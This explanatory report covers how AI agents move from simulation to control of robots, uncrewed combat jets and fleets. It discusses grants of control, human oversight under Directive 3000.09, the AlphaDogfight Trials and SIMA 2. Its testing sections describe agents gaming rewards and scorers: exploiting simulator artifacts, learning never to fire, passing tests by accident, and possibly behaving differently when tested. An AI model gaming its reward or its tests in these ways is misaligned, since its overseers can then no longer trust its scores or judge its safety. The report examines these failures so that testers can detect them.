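# Moving an AI system from simulation to the control of robots, aircraft, ships and fleets, and how each step is overseen

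## What is handed over at each step from simulation to fleet

Autonomous control of a machine means software, rather than a person, chooses what the machine does next. Autopilots have done this in a narrow way for about a century, by holding a heading or height set by the pilot. Newer systems follow broader instructions. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot in flight gave general directions to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by Anduril, and the jet's software worked out the manoeuvres (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026). The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032, in a planned fleet of 1,000.

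Developers give an AI system control of a fleet one piece at a time, and some person or office has to agree to each increase. It is easy to lose track of what they have agreed to, because a word like "autonomous" covers steering, choosing a route, choosing a target and firing at it.

### Agents, policies and simulated bodies

An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal over many steps. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into its next action. If o is what the sensors report and a is the command sent to the motors, the policy π is the function a = π(o), which the computer computes repeatedly, often many times a second. (Many policies also use a memory of earlier observations, or pick among actions partly at random.) A training program produced the rule by adjusting a large set of numbers until the resulting actions scored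 well, and no engineer wrote it out line by line. An approver therefore cannot read the policy like a checklist and has to rely heavily on how the machine behaves.

A simulation is a program that calculates how a body and its surroundings would respond to each command, such as how far a joint would turn or how much lift a wing would produce. The body, called an avatar, exists only in the simulation or game, so crashing it ten thousand times uses only computing time. But the calculations are approximations, and an agent may perform differently on the real machine, a difference engineers call the reality gap.

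### The sequence of steps

From the avatar to the fleet, the decisions fall into a rough order:

1. A simulated body. The agent moves an avatar, and its mistakes stay inside the computer.
2. A robot in a laboratory. The agent now moves real motors and real weight, usually behind a barrier and within reach of an emergency stop.
3. A vehicle with a safety operator. The agent drives, sails or flies in the open, while a trained person at the controls stands ready to take over.
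4. An uncrewed vehicle. Nobody on board can catch a mistake, so supervision depends on a data link and on whatever protections the builders put in the vehicle.
5. An armed vehicle. The machine carries something whose purpose is to destroy.
6. Many vehicles. One system directs a group, and one person may answer for more machines than anyone can watch.

The YFQ-44A has been through the later part of this list in about a year. It first flew in the autumn of 2025 with no one on board and no one on a stick. By Anduril's account, which Tiền Phong's *Máy bay chiến đấu không người lái YFQ-44A Fury của Mỹ* relays, the aircraft followed a preset programme from taxi to landing and ran its own flight controls while people supervised. In 2026 it carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling. They then tested whether the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands exactly, in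 a simulated setting, and only after that did it fire a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. (Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, is the Air Force's name for uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters.)

Institutions are furthest ahead of the published tests at the last step. The October flight involved one F-22 and one YFQ-44A. Yet Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters over scattered drone programmes, to reach initial operating capability. The command is still a proposal. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare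 Through Project Agincourt* explains that its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its powers may need legislation. The same article lists systems the US Army wants to field faster, by fiscal year 2028, including autonomous fires (artillery and missiles), combat vehicles, resupply boats, breaching systems and reconnaissance.

Steps can also overlap in a single demonstration. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation systems command, describes one in which two real BQM-177A target drones flew under autonomous control, which is the uncrewed step. Their lead aircraft, an F/A-18, and two enemy aircraft were simulated, as in the first step.

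The list orders decisions rather than tracing the development of one agent, since most programmes build a separate system for each machine. The U.S. Air Force selects its jets' airframes and software separately. In February 2026 it expected to choose later that year between two airframes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and between autonomy software from Collins Aerospace and from Shield AI, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports. Both airframes are meant to accept either company's software. Earlier that month, the Air Force had announced that it had validated an open architecture for taking technology from any vendor.

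An approver has to ask which parts of the system are being carried over to the next step. Suppose a policy has flown a target drone for a hundred hours without trouble, and its maker now offers it for a fighter-sized jet. If the jet uses the same trained model, unchanged, those hours are fairly direct evidence about how it will perform, though the jet's weight, speed and sensors differ. If the maker keeps the software (the code for navigation, messages and task planning) but trains a new policy to go inside it, the hours are decent evidence about bugs in the code but weak evidence about the new policy's choices. If the maker reuses only the training method, the hours are mostly evidence of the engineers' skill.

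A shared product name does not establish that two aircraft use the same learned components. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the Navy's target drones in NAVAIR's demonstration, and Shield AI is also one of the two firms competing to supply the Air Force's jets. Before counting one aircraft's record toward the other's, an approver should have the supplier state in writing whether the two would share any learned component.

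### Control grows along several lines at once

The six steps combine at least six quantities, and a programme can increase one without changing the others. The first is the machine itself, with its mass and speed. The second is the operating envelope, meaning the place, weather, speed, traffic and task in which the agent has permission to act. The others are the agent's authority to act unasked, the harm the machine could do, the number of machines, and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

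Possible harm and the software's authority changed separately in the July missile test and the October flight. In July, possible harm rose because a live missile left the aircraft, though the Air Force held the test in secluded airspace against a target that was not physically there. The software's authority stayed low. Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time* reports that the jet ran the full weapon sequence only after a human operator had authorised it. In October, authority rose because the software interpreted broad directives, but possible harm fell because the combat was simulated. Neither test combined a live weapon with a broad order, which would be unclear to someone who knew only that the YFQ-44A had "reached the armed step".

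A system can also be given a lot of authority for a very short time. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that loiters before it strikes, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but a person flew the weapon most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, uses the weapon to show that engineering determines only part of what a machine does on its own.

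The number of machines deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because there is constant economic pressure to raise it. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Software that lets one person direct many drones removes the need for a crew that size for each drone. But a fault in shared software can appear in every machine at once, and separately piloted drones are not exposed to that risk in the same way.

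How well a supervisor can protect against mistakes depends on whether the system's actions can be undone. A pilot who dislikes the course a drone has taken can send it a new one. Firing a missile cannot be undone, so a stop button protects against a bad shot only if the supervisor can press it before the missile is fired.

### What a written grant of control contains

A grant of control is a written permission that fixes which machines an agent may operate, where, for what, and with what authority. In practice the parts of it tend to sit in different offices. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a repost of a 2026 Pentagon release (the Department of Defense now also goes by Department of War), names four hurdles for a counter-drone system alone: an authority to operate, radio-spectrum clearance, a weapons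 safety review and a legal review. Put together, a complete grant would have to cover the following:

- the machine's configuration, and the exact version of its software and of the learned policy;
- the operating envelope, with a start date and an end date;
- what the agent may do unasked, what it must ask permission for, and what it may never do;
- for an armed machine, the targets or the rule for choosing them, and the weapons it may use;
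- how many machines it covers, and whether they may swap tasks among themselves;
- who supervises, with what training, over which link, and by what means that person can stop the machine;
- what the machine does when the link fails or when it leaves its envelope;
- which changes end the permission, who signed it, and who can withdraw it.

US weapons policy already demands several of these. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else break off or get new input from the operator. Senior officials' approval of an autonomous weapon lapses if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what those officials reviewed. Other entries are harder to fill in. Tom's Hardware's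 *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that the Air Force still has to find out how a CCA would carry on when interrupted communications stop its instructions.

The entry on changes is the most important, as the counter-drone memorandum shows. Once a weapons safety review has covered a system in a given configuration and use, the services may not repeat the review unless an important change has introduced a new risk. This rule is sensible, and it ties the permission to a specific configuration and use. But the memorandum also directs officials to use earlier approvals and test data to speed up "comparable" decisions, and two versions of a learned policy can differ greatly even if they look comparable on a form.

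### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it, so it carries on if that person falls asleep.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe human oversight of particular functions, but people constantly apply them to whole machines. When Lockheed Martin had an F-22 pilot direct a drone in November 2025, New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* described the pilot as on the loop, a supervisor able to intervene. In the YFQ-44A's missile test, the same Air Force programme kept a person in the loop for the shot. One aircraft could use both arrangements in a single flight, and Tom's Hardware rightly treats tactical autonomy, flight control and weapons authorisation as functions that need separate tests.

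Official statements about the loop also need careful reading. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reporters read it, and according to their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future, but the official's wording leaves unclear which decisions count as "critical".

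### The categories of Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it does not cover most of the steps above until a weapon is put on board.

A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator only has to decide which targets to engage.

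An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons built so that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. Some autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones do not.

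The 2012 edition of the directive used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, no internationally agreed definition existed when the new text appeared, and the 2012 wording had become widely used in the debate abroad.

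The categories are harder to apply to a real weapon, because its users may not let it do everything it can. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate in groups, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. By that account, the drones are used as semi-autonomous weapons, though they have much of the capacity of autonomous ones.

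Outsiders often cannot tell how much control has been handed over to a weapon. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U munition as able to choose and strike targets with no operator. The CSIS paper calls the V2U fully autonomous but states in the same paragraph that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

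### Whether the categories still fit

On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have come out. The order started an argument about how much of the directive needs changing.

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon. They say readers of the directive picture a drone or a missile, while the choice of target is moving into the software that directs these weapons, which merges sensor feeds, matches targets to weapons and decides when to strike. Ukraine's Delta system, which shares a live picture of the battlefield and keeps hundreds of drone types from interfering with one another, shows how central such software has become. Bondar and Mande would count as an autonomous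 weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software directing the force. Otherwise, they argue, the software that makes the lethal decision escapes the tests and accountability that apply to the munition.

The Just Security article proposes keeping the three categories and defining their terms more precisely. Its best example is the term "specific target group". The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as a model of tank. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes ago, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, so the responsibility of the commander who approved the original target becomes unclear. The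 article also asks which category would cover software that plans operations for commanders, and it concedes that autonomy may stop being mainly a feature of individual weapons.

The two sides see much the same gap, though the present text may already cover more of it than Bondar and Mande allow. Under that text, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets selected by an operator, who must be a person. If command software picks a target with no human choice and passes it to a missile, on a plain reading no operator has selected the target, and the missile and software together behave as an autonomous weapon. The text deals poorly with the case where software proposes forty targets and a tired officer clicks "accept" on each, because an operator has formally selected every one.

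The CSIS proposal has its own drafting problem. Its formal definition covers agents "capable of selecting and engaging" targets, which would seem to reclassify a drone like the Altius even if its users firmly require approval for each shot. A later sentence covers any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which, read literally, includes software that plans fuel deliveries. For someone who has to sign a grant of control, the useful part of the proposal is the narrower idea of finding where in the chain the target is chosen and making sure the permission covers whatever chooses it.

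### An order to "defend this area"

Suppose a fighter pilot orders an uncrewed jet to defend a patch of sky. Similar orders have been given in tests. In NAVAIR's demonstration, the virtual F/A-18 directed the two target drones to defend set patrol locations, and they responded when the simulated enemies tried to move in. In a February 2026 exercise, an MQ-20, a General Atomics jet, changed course, adjusted its waypoints and flew patrol patterns on an F-22's orders, according to Defense Magazine's *USAF Achieves Breakthrough*. Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* quotes the maker's president as saying that the software could "utilize onboard sensors to make independent decisions". The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or software details for the YFQ-44A flight in October, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy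 test*. The division below is therefore based on the order itself and does not describe any particular aircraft.

| Choice | Who makes it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which jet defends, and which area | The pilot | Yes, with a new order |
| When the task begins | The pilot | Yes, with a new order |
| What counts as hostile, and whether weapons are available | Commanders and planners, before take-off | Only if a message can reach the jet |
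| Where to patrol, how high and how fast | The software | Yes |
| Whether to switch on the radar | The software | No, if an enemy has already detected it |
| Which contact to treat as an intruder | The software | Yes, until the jet acts on it |
| Which intruder to meet first | The software | Partly, since fuel and time have gone |
| How close to fly, and whether to give chase outside the area | The software | Not if the other side takes it for an attack |
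| When to leave for lack of fuel | The software | Yes, while fuel remains |
| Whether to fire | Whoever the grant names | No |

The pilot has made very few of these choices and, when busy, may not realize it. Several of the software's choices could start a fight even if the jet never fires. An order that specifies only an area, such as "whatever flies into this box", seems to describe a general class of target much more than a particular flight of enemy aircraft. On a plain reading of the directive, a pilot who gives that order has not selected a target group.

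The jet's legal category therefore depends on the last row of the table. If the pilot must select each target aircraft before the jet may fire, the jet is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it flies itself. If it may fire on intruders it chooses itself while the pilot watches and can call it off in time, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the jet loses its data link but keeps its permission to fire, the pilot can no longer call it off, even though the order and the software have not changed.

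## Training and testing an agent in simulation

Developers usually first train an agent in a simulated body, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes a huge number of errors. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical score for the results, and changes its policy to score higher.

### How an agent learns from reward

A simulator keeps a complete description of its world at each moment, called the state. In a simulated dogfight (a close-range fight between aircraft), the state includes the position, speed and heading of both jets. The agent gets some or all of the state as its observation, and its policy turns that into an action, such as moving the stick to the left. The simulator then works out the next state and issues a reward, a number that is positive for results the designers want and negative for those they don't. The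 cycle repeats until one side wins or time runs out, and one complete run is called an episode.

If r₁ is the reward at the first step and the episode lasts T steps, the episode's return is

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training searches for the policy with the highest average return over many episodes. (Designers often shrink later rewards slightly, so that a quick win counts for more than a slow one.) After each batch of episodes, the training program makes the actions that led to better returns than expected a little more likely, and the others a little less. Nobody tells the agent which of several thousand stick movements won the fight. Over enough episodes, the useful movements turn up more often in the winning runs.

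An untrained agent may fight for a very long time without winning, and if it is rewarded only for winning, it has nothing to learn from. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes two remedies. The first is reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards along the way. This speeds up learning but often encourages behaviour nobody intended. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each second it spends behind its opponent and 100 points for a win. It would earn 120 points by winning after 20 seconds in that position, but 300 by trailing the opponent for five minutes without firing, so training would favour never firing. The second remedy is curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves toward the real one as its success rate rises.

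A fighting agent also needs an opponent of about its own strength. In self-play, the agent fights earlier versions of itself. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), where DeMay and his co-authors work, a training system called the Coliseum stores frozen copies of an agent's past versions. The newest version fights these copies, facing the stronger ones more often. Once it wins a large enough share of its fights, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the store and continues training. The system rates the versions with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players.

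These ratings only compare versions of the same agent. If every version has the same weakness, no stored opponent will exploit it, and the ratings will keep rising. Heron Systems, a small American company, tried to avoid this by training its dogfighting agent, Falco, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, ways of controlling the plane and network designs, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

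### Why simulation comes first, and how realistic to make it

Falco trained for about five weeks in total and gained what Aviation Week describes as the equivalent of 30 years' experience in the F-16, roughly 300 times faster than real time. Training in simulation was also far cheaper than training in real aircraft. At the first public test, in November 2019, the competing agents struggled even to fly the simulated F-16, and learning to do so in real ones would have destroyed many jets and possibly killed people.

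Testers should check what a large training figure counts. The same article mentions both "at least 4 billion training examples" and "billions of dogfights", but if 4 billion dogfights took place in 30 years of flying, each would have lasted about a quarter of a second. The examples were more likely single control decisions. Falco made about ten of those a second, so 4 billion of them would take roughly 13 years of flying, which is the same order of magnitude as 30 years.

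The tester also has to decide how closely the simulator should match reality, which engineers call its fidelity. More detail takes more computing, so the agent gets fewer episodes for the same money. It makes sense to start with the decision being tested. A rough model of the wing will probably do for testing whether an agent turns toward the right opponent. But if the test is whether it can hold a gun on a target half a mile away, small delays in the sensors and control surfaces could change the result. A tester can check this by varying the delay across the range that engineers consider possible. If the success rate barely changes, a rough value is good enough, but if it drops sharply, someone has to measure the delay on the real machine.

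Testers draw scenarios from the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system will eventually be allowed to control the machine. Randomly drawn scenarios can be used to estimate ordinary performance, provided their distribution matches the conditions the machine will meet. Random draws seldom produce the worst cases, so testers also write difficult scenarios by hand. They should report the two sets of results separately, because a pass rate on hand-picked emergencies doesn't estimate how often the machine will fail in service, and an average of the two has no clear meaning. Testers should also withhold some scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise train the system on them.

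### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator from an open-source flight model and wrote the practice opponents, which ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level like a cruise missile, to an agent that had learned through self-play. The eight teams included a university research institute, several small firms and Lockheed Martin.

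The teams received APL's opponents in advance to train against, so their results against those opponents partly measured how well they had prepared for a known test. The later rounds, in which the teams' agents fought one another, were harder to prepare for. DARPA also barred the agents from learning during the events, so each result measured the performance of a fixed policy.

In the finals, on 18–20 August 2020, Falco beat Aurora's agent by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. It then fought a human F-16 pilot known by his call sign, Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. They fought five times, from neutral starting positions at various altitudes, with Banger wearing a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights (DARPA, 2020), and the match took about ten minutes.

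Heron's agent, Falco, usually turned straight at its opponent and scored hits as the two aircraft closed. Banger, the human pilot, adapted and lasted longer each round but never hit Falco, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. In the last fight, he descended toward the minimum permitted altitude. This was a clever choice because earlier versions of the agent had dropped below that altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had worked on the fault before the finals, and Falco stayed above the limit.

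Five wins are a small sample. An agent that beat this pilot only 55 per cent of the time would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. Several conditions of the contest also helped the software, which is a bigger problem for anyone considering its use in real aircraft.

Most importantly, Falco had perfect information. It received the exact state of both aircraft at every moment, whereas a real jet would have to estimate its opponent's position from sensor readings that are delayed, noisy and sometimes missing. In the earlier notation, Falco's observation o was effectively the state itself. APL designed Banger's headset display to match the information Falco received, but he had to read it while flying, and Falco got the numbers directly.

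In practice fights, US pilots normally may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and the rules restrict head-on gunshots. The simulation enforced neither limit, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger had spent years building habits around these limits, and he said the AI could exploit his discomfort with head-on shots. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, acknowledged that the set-up put the human pilot at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

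Some conditions favoured Banger. Unlike Falco, he could learn between fights, and he sat in a chair through turns that would have pressed him hard into the seat of a real F-16. The evidence gives no reason to think these advantages made up for the conditions that didn't favour him.

DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". This is good evidence that software can aim better than a person when it is given the true positions, but it does not show how well Falco would have done with a radar's estimate of them.

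### Agents for many virtual worlds

Falco could fly one aircraft in one kind of fight. Other developers want agents that can act in many virtual worlds, partly because they hope broad practice will prepare the agents to control robots. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) stresses that skill within one game and transfer to another are separate achievements. A tester needs a separate score for each.

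The best-documented of these agents is Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from late 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and produces actions. Developers also use models of this kind to control robots. SIMA 2 plays video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse, and has no access to a game's internal data. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

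*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from a small version of Gemini, Google's language model. The team first taught the model to imitate recordings of people playing commercial games and moving through research simulations, adding a smaller set of examples with reasoning and dialogue written by a larger Gemini model. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. Without this training, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the ten training worlds, and a larger one 7.0 per cent. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players.

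Learning to act also weakened some of the model's other abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8.4 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4 per cent lower on mathematics and 19.5 per cent lower on science questions. The developers call these losses minor. Still, an approver who relied on the original model's published reasoning scores would overrate the agent.

The team tested SIMA 2 in unseen worlds using ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game and completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories. People new to the games scored about 32 per cent on a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19 per cent on a sample of the Minecraft tasks. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player but warns against close comparison because the two tended to fail for different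 reasons. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

Minecraft was "unseen" only in the sense that the team kept it out of SIMA 2's gameplay training. The internet is full of Minecraft material, and Gemini had already learned about the game. ASKA is the better test of a new world because it came out only in 2024, although its players gather wood, craft tools and fight much as they do in the training games.

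SIMA 2 can also practise without human examples. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the first version reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter, while later versions passed them all and averaged higher scores than experienced human players. But the same model scored both the training attempts and the final ones, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly rather than from playing better. A separate test in a new game is more convincing, because the trained agent, following people's instructions, got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

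DeepMind appears not to have released a SIMA 3 by late October 2026. In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described the company's work with game developers on new kinds of play. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a model more relevant to robots, which generates an interactive world as the user moves through it. SIMA 2 had already practised in worlds from the previous version, Genie 3, where training on city scenes also improved its results on most tasks in natural landscapes. Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and DeepMind proposes using it to train robots (The Indian Express, *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*).

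Scores from other general game agents are hard to compare with SIMA 2's. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports performance near or above human level in most of the unfamiliar browser games it was tested on. However, each score was the best of at least five runs, and the game was paused while the model worked out its next move. An aircraft can't pause while a model computes, and an approver cares more about the worst run than the best one. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to 38 per cent.

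The claims about robots go well beyond these tests. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) says the agent offers "a strong path toward application in robotics", because navigation and tool use are building blocks for physical work. The technical paper makes a more cautious claim, about physical worlds "eventually". All its experiments took place on a screen, and it lists precise low-level control as one of the agent's unsolved problems. Togelius was open-minded about robots but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

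DeepMind also builds models specifically for robots. One released in July (Google DeepMind, 2026) can adapt to a completely new robot body with only a few hours of data, but it still needs new data for each new body.

### How a good score can mislead

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward in the simulator, whether it relies on real skill or on a programming error. Suppose a flight simulator updates its physics 50 times a second, and wiggling the controls rapidly makes rounding errors add up, giving the aircraft speed it could not gain in reality. The agent would probably learn to do this in training, and would then win fights with energy that no real aircraft has.

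Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, suspected something similar after Falco's win. According to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he had noticed peculiar behaviour in the fights and said the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". This was only a suspicion, but the contest was known to simulate the gun inaccurately, and that shaped how Falco fought.

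Each aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing shells. Real shells take about a second to travel that far, and a jet crossing at 400 knots moves almost 700 feet in that time, so a real gun has to point well ahead of its target. Bell said Heron won many fights against Lockheed Martin because its agent held the cone on target more steadily and kept doing damage in the fractions of a second when Lockheed Martin's cone slipped off. Some of that steadiness would surely help with a real gun, but the contest can't show how much.

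A tester could replace the cone with simulated shells and repeat the same fights. A sharp fall in the win rate would mean that much of the policy's skill depended on the cone. Testers can look for unknown flaws in a similar way, by running the policy in a second simulator written by different people and checking whether it does much worse. Other warning signs are a sudden jump in reward during training and a winning manoeuvre that no experienced pilot can explain.

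Scoring programs can have flaws too. SIMA 1's tests could count a task as done as soon as certain text appeared on the screen, so an agent might pass by accident. For SIMA 2, the team changed many tasks to require the text to stay on screen for several seconds, and in some it limited what the agent could do after finishing. SIMA 1 scored lower on the revised and expanded tests, which suggests that accidental passes may have raised its earlier scores.

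A simulator may never produce some rare events. If something happens once in 10,000 flights, 1,000 randomly drawn flights have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Designers may also remove a rare event on purpose. With AlphaDogfight's cone, the teams did not have to teach their agents when to pull the trigger, for which Bell said the data were "really sparse". That made training easier, but it removed the decision that someone approving an armed aircraft would most want to examine.

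Generated worlds might help agents rehearse rare situations that have little real data, and DeepMind intends Genie 4 partly for this purpose, according to news.at's *Genie 4*. But the company admits that objects can change during longer sessions and that complicated physics remains a research problem. A model that learns from recordings also has the fewest examples of these rare situations, so its version of a rare accident may look convincing but be wrong. To find what the simulation is missing, a tester can take a list of real incidents and near misses and count how many simulated episodes contain each type. If the count for a type is zero, the overall score is no evidence of how the agent would handle it.

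The reward may leave out something that matters. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that in its first three rounds, Falco flew directly at its opponents and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The contest rewarded damage to the opponent and enforced no safe distance, so Falco had little reason to keep one. Whether that omission was a mistake depends on the intended use. Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that head-on shot against a real enemy, but the same policy would be dangerous in a training exercise against a crewed aircraft.

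Testers can catch this by recording quantities that the reward ignores, such as the smallest distance between aircraft, the fuel left and the strain on the airframe. If these get worse as the score improves, the agent is paying for its score with something the designers forgot to price. (None of these checks would reliably catch an agent that recognises a test and behaves differently in it.)

### What a pass in simulation establishes

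Passing a simulation test shows only that this version of the policy reached a certain success rate in this version of the simulator, on scenarios chosen in a particular way. Any claim about a real machine also needs evidence that the simulator models the relevant physics, sensors and opponents accurately, and the agent's score is not evidence of that.

Testers often learn more from a failure in simulation than from a success. An agent that can't stay above a minimum altitude with perfect information is unlikely to manage it with worse information, so simulation is an easy way to reject candidates. Heron used simulation this way between the trials, finding and removing the altitude fault long before anyone considered putting the agent in an aircraft.

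At the contest's opening, DARPA's acting deputy director said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. DeMay and colleagues wrote afterwards that technical and cultural challenges remained, and DARPA planned to fly the algorithms on small drones before full-size aircraft (the X-62A, a modified F-16, later took that role). That plan fits the evidence better than the deputy director's claim, because a good simulation result justifies a first hardware trial in which people can contain a mistake and the conditions are ones the simulator covered.

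SIMA 2 outputs key presses and mouse movements, so even the first trial would require engineers to build a layer that turns these into motor commands. SIMA 2's game scores provide no evidence about whether that layer is safe.

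## Moving the agent onto a real robot

On a real robot, the policy's commands go to motors and its observations come from cameras and joint sensors. Its success rate usually falls. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained policies for robot arms entirely in simulation and ran more than 10,000 trials on real arms. Their best training method gave a success rate of 70.8 per cent in simulated tests with unfamiliar scenes and 42.8 per cent in the real ones.

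A survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separates this drop in results, which they call the performance gap, from the mismatch between the simulated and real worlds that causes it. If J_sim(π) is the average return of policy π in the simulator and J_real(π) is its average return on the robot, then

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Engineers can reduce this number without building a perfect simulator. A policy that keeps a robot walking safely on both ice and carpet doesn't need to have been trained on the exact friction of the laboratory floor.

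### Where the gap comes from

Contact between the robot and objects causes much of the difficulty. To save computing time, simulators usually treat objects as rigid bodies that follow a simple friction rule. Real fingertips squash, friction changes with speed, and a cup can stick, slip and come loose within a single grasp. Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they varied every aspect of the scene during training, the arms pressed a bell in 54 per cent of simulated tests and 49.7 per cent of real ones, but hit a block with a hammer in 49 per cent of simulated tests and only 11.5 per cent of real ones.

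Sensor noise is hard to simulate accurately. Many simulators add a random error of fixed average size to each reading, but a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and tends to lose data at the edges of objects, which is often where it is needed for gripping.

Simulated motors typically respond instantly, but real motors, gears and electronics lag behind the command. If a robot's hand moves at 1 metre per second and the total delay from camera to motor is 50 milliseconds, the hand is 5 centimetres beyond where the image showed it by the time the motor responds, which is enough to miss a cup handle.

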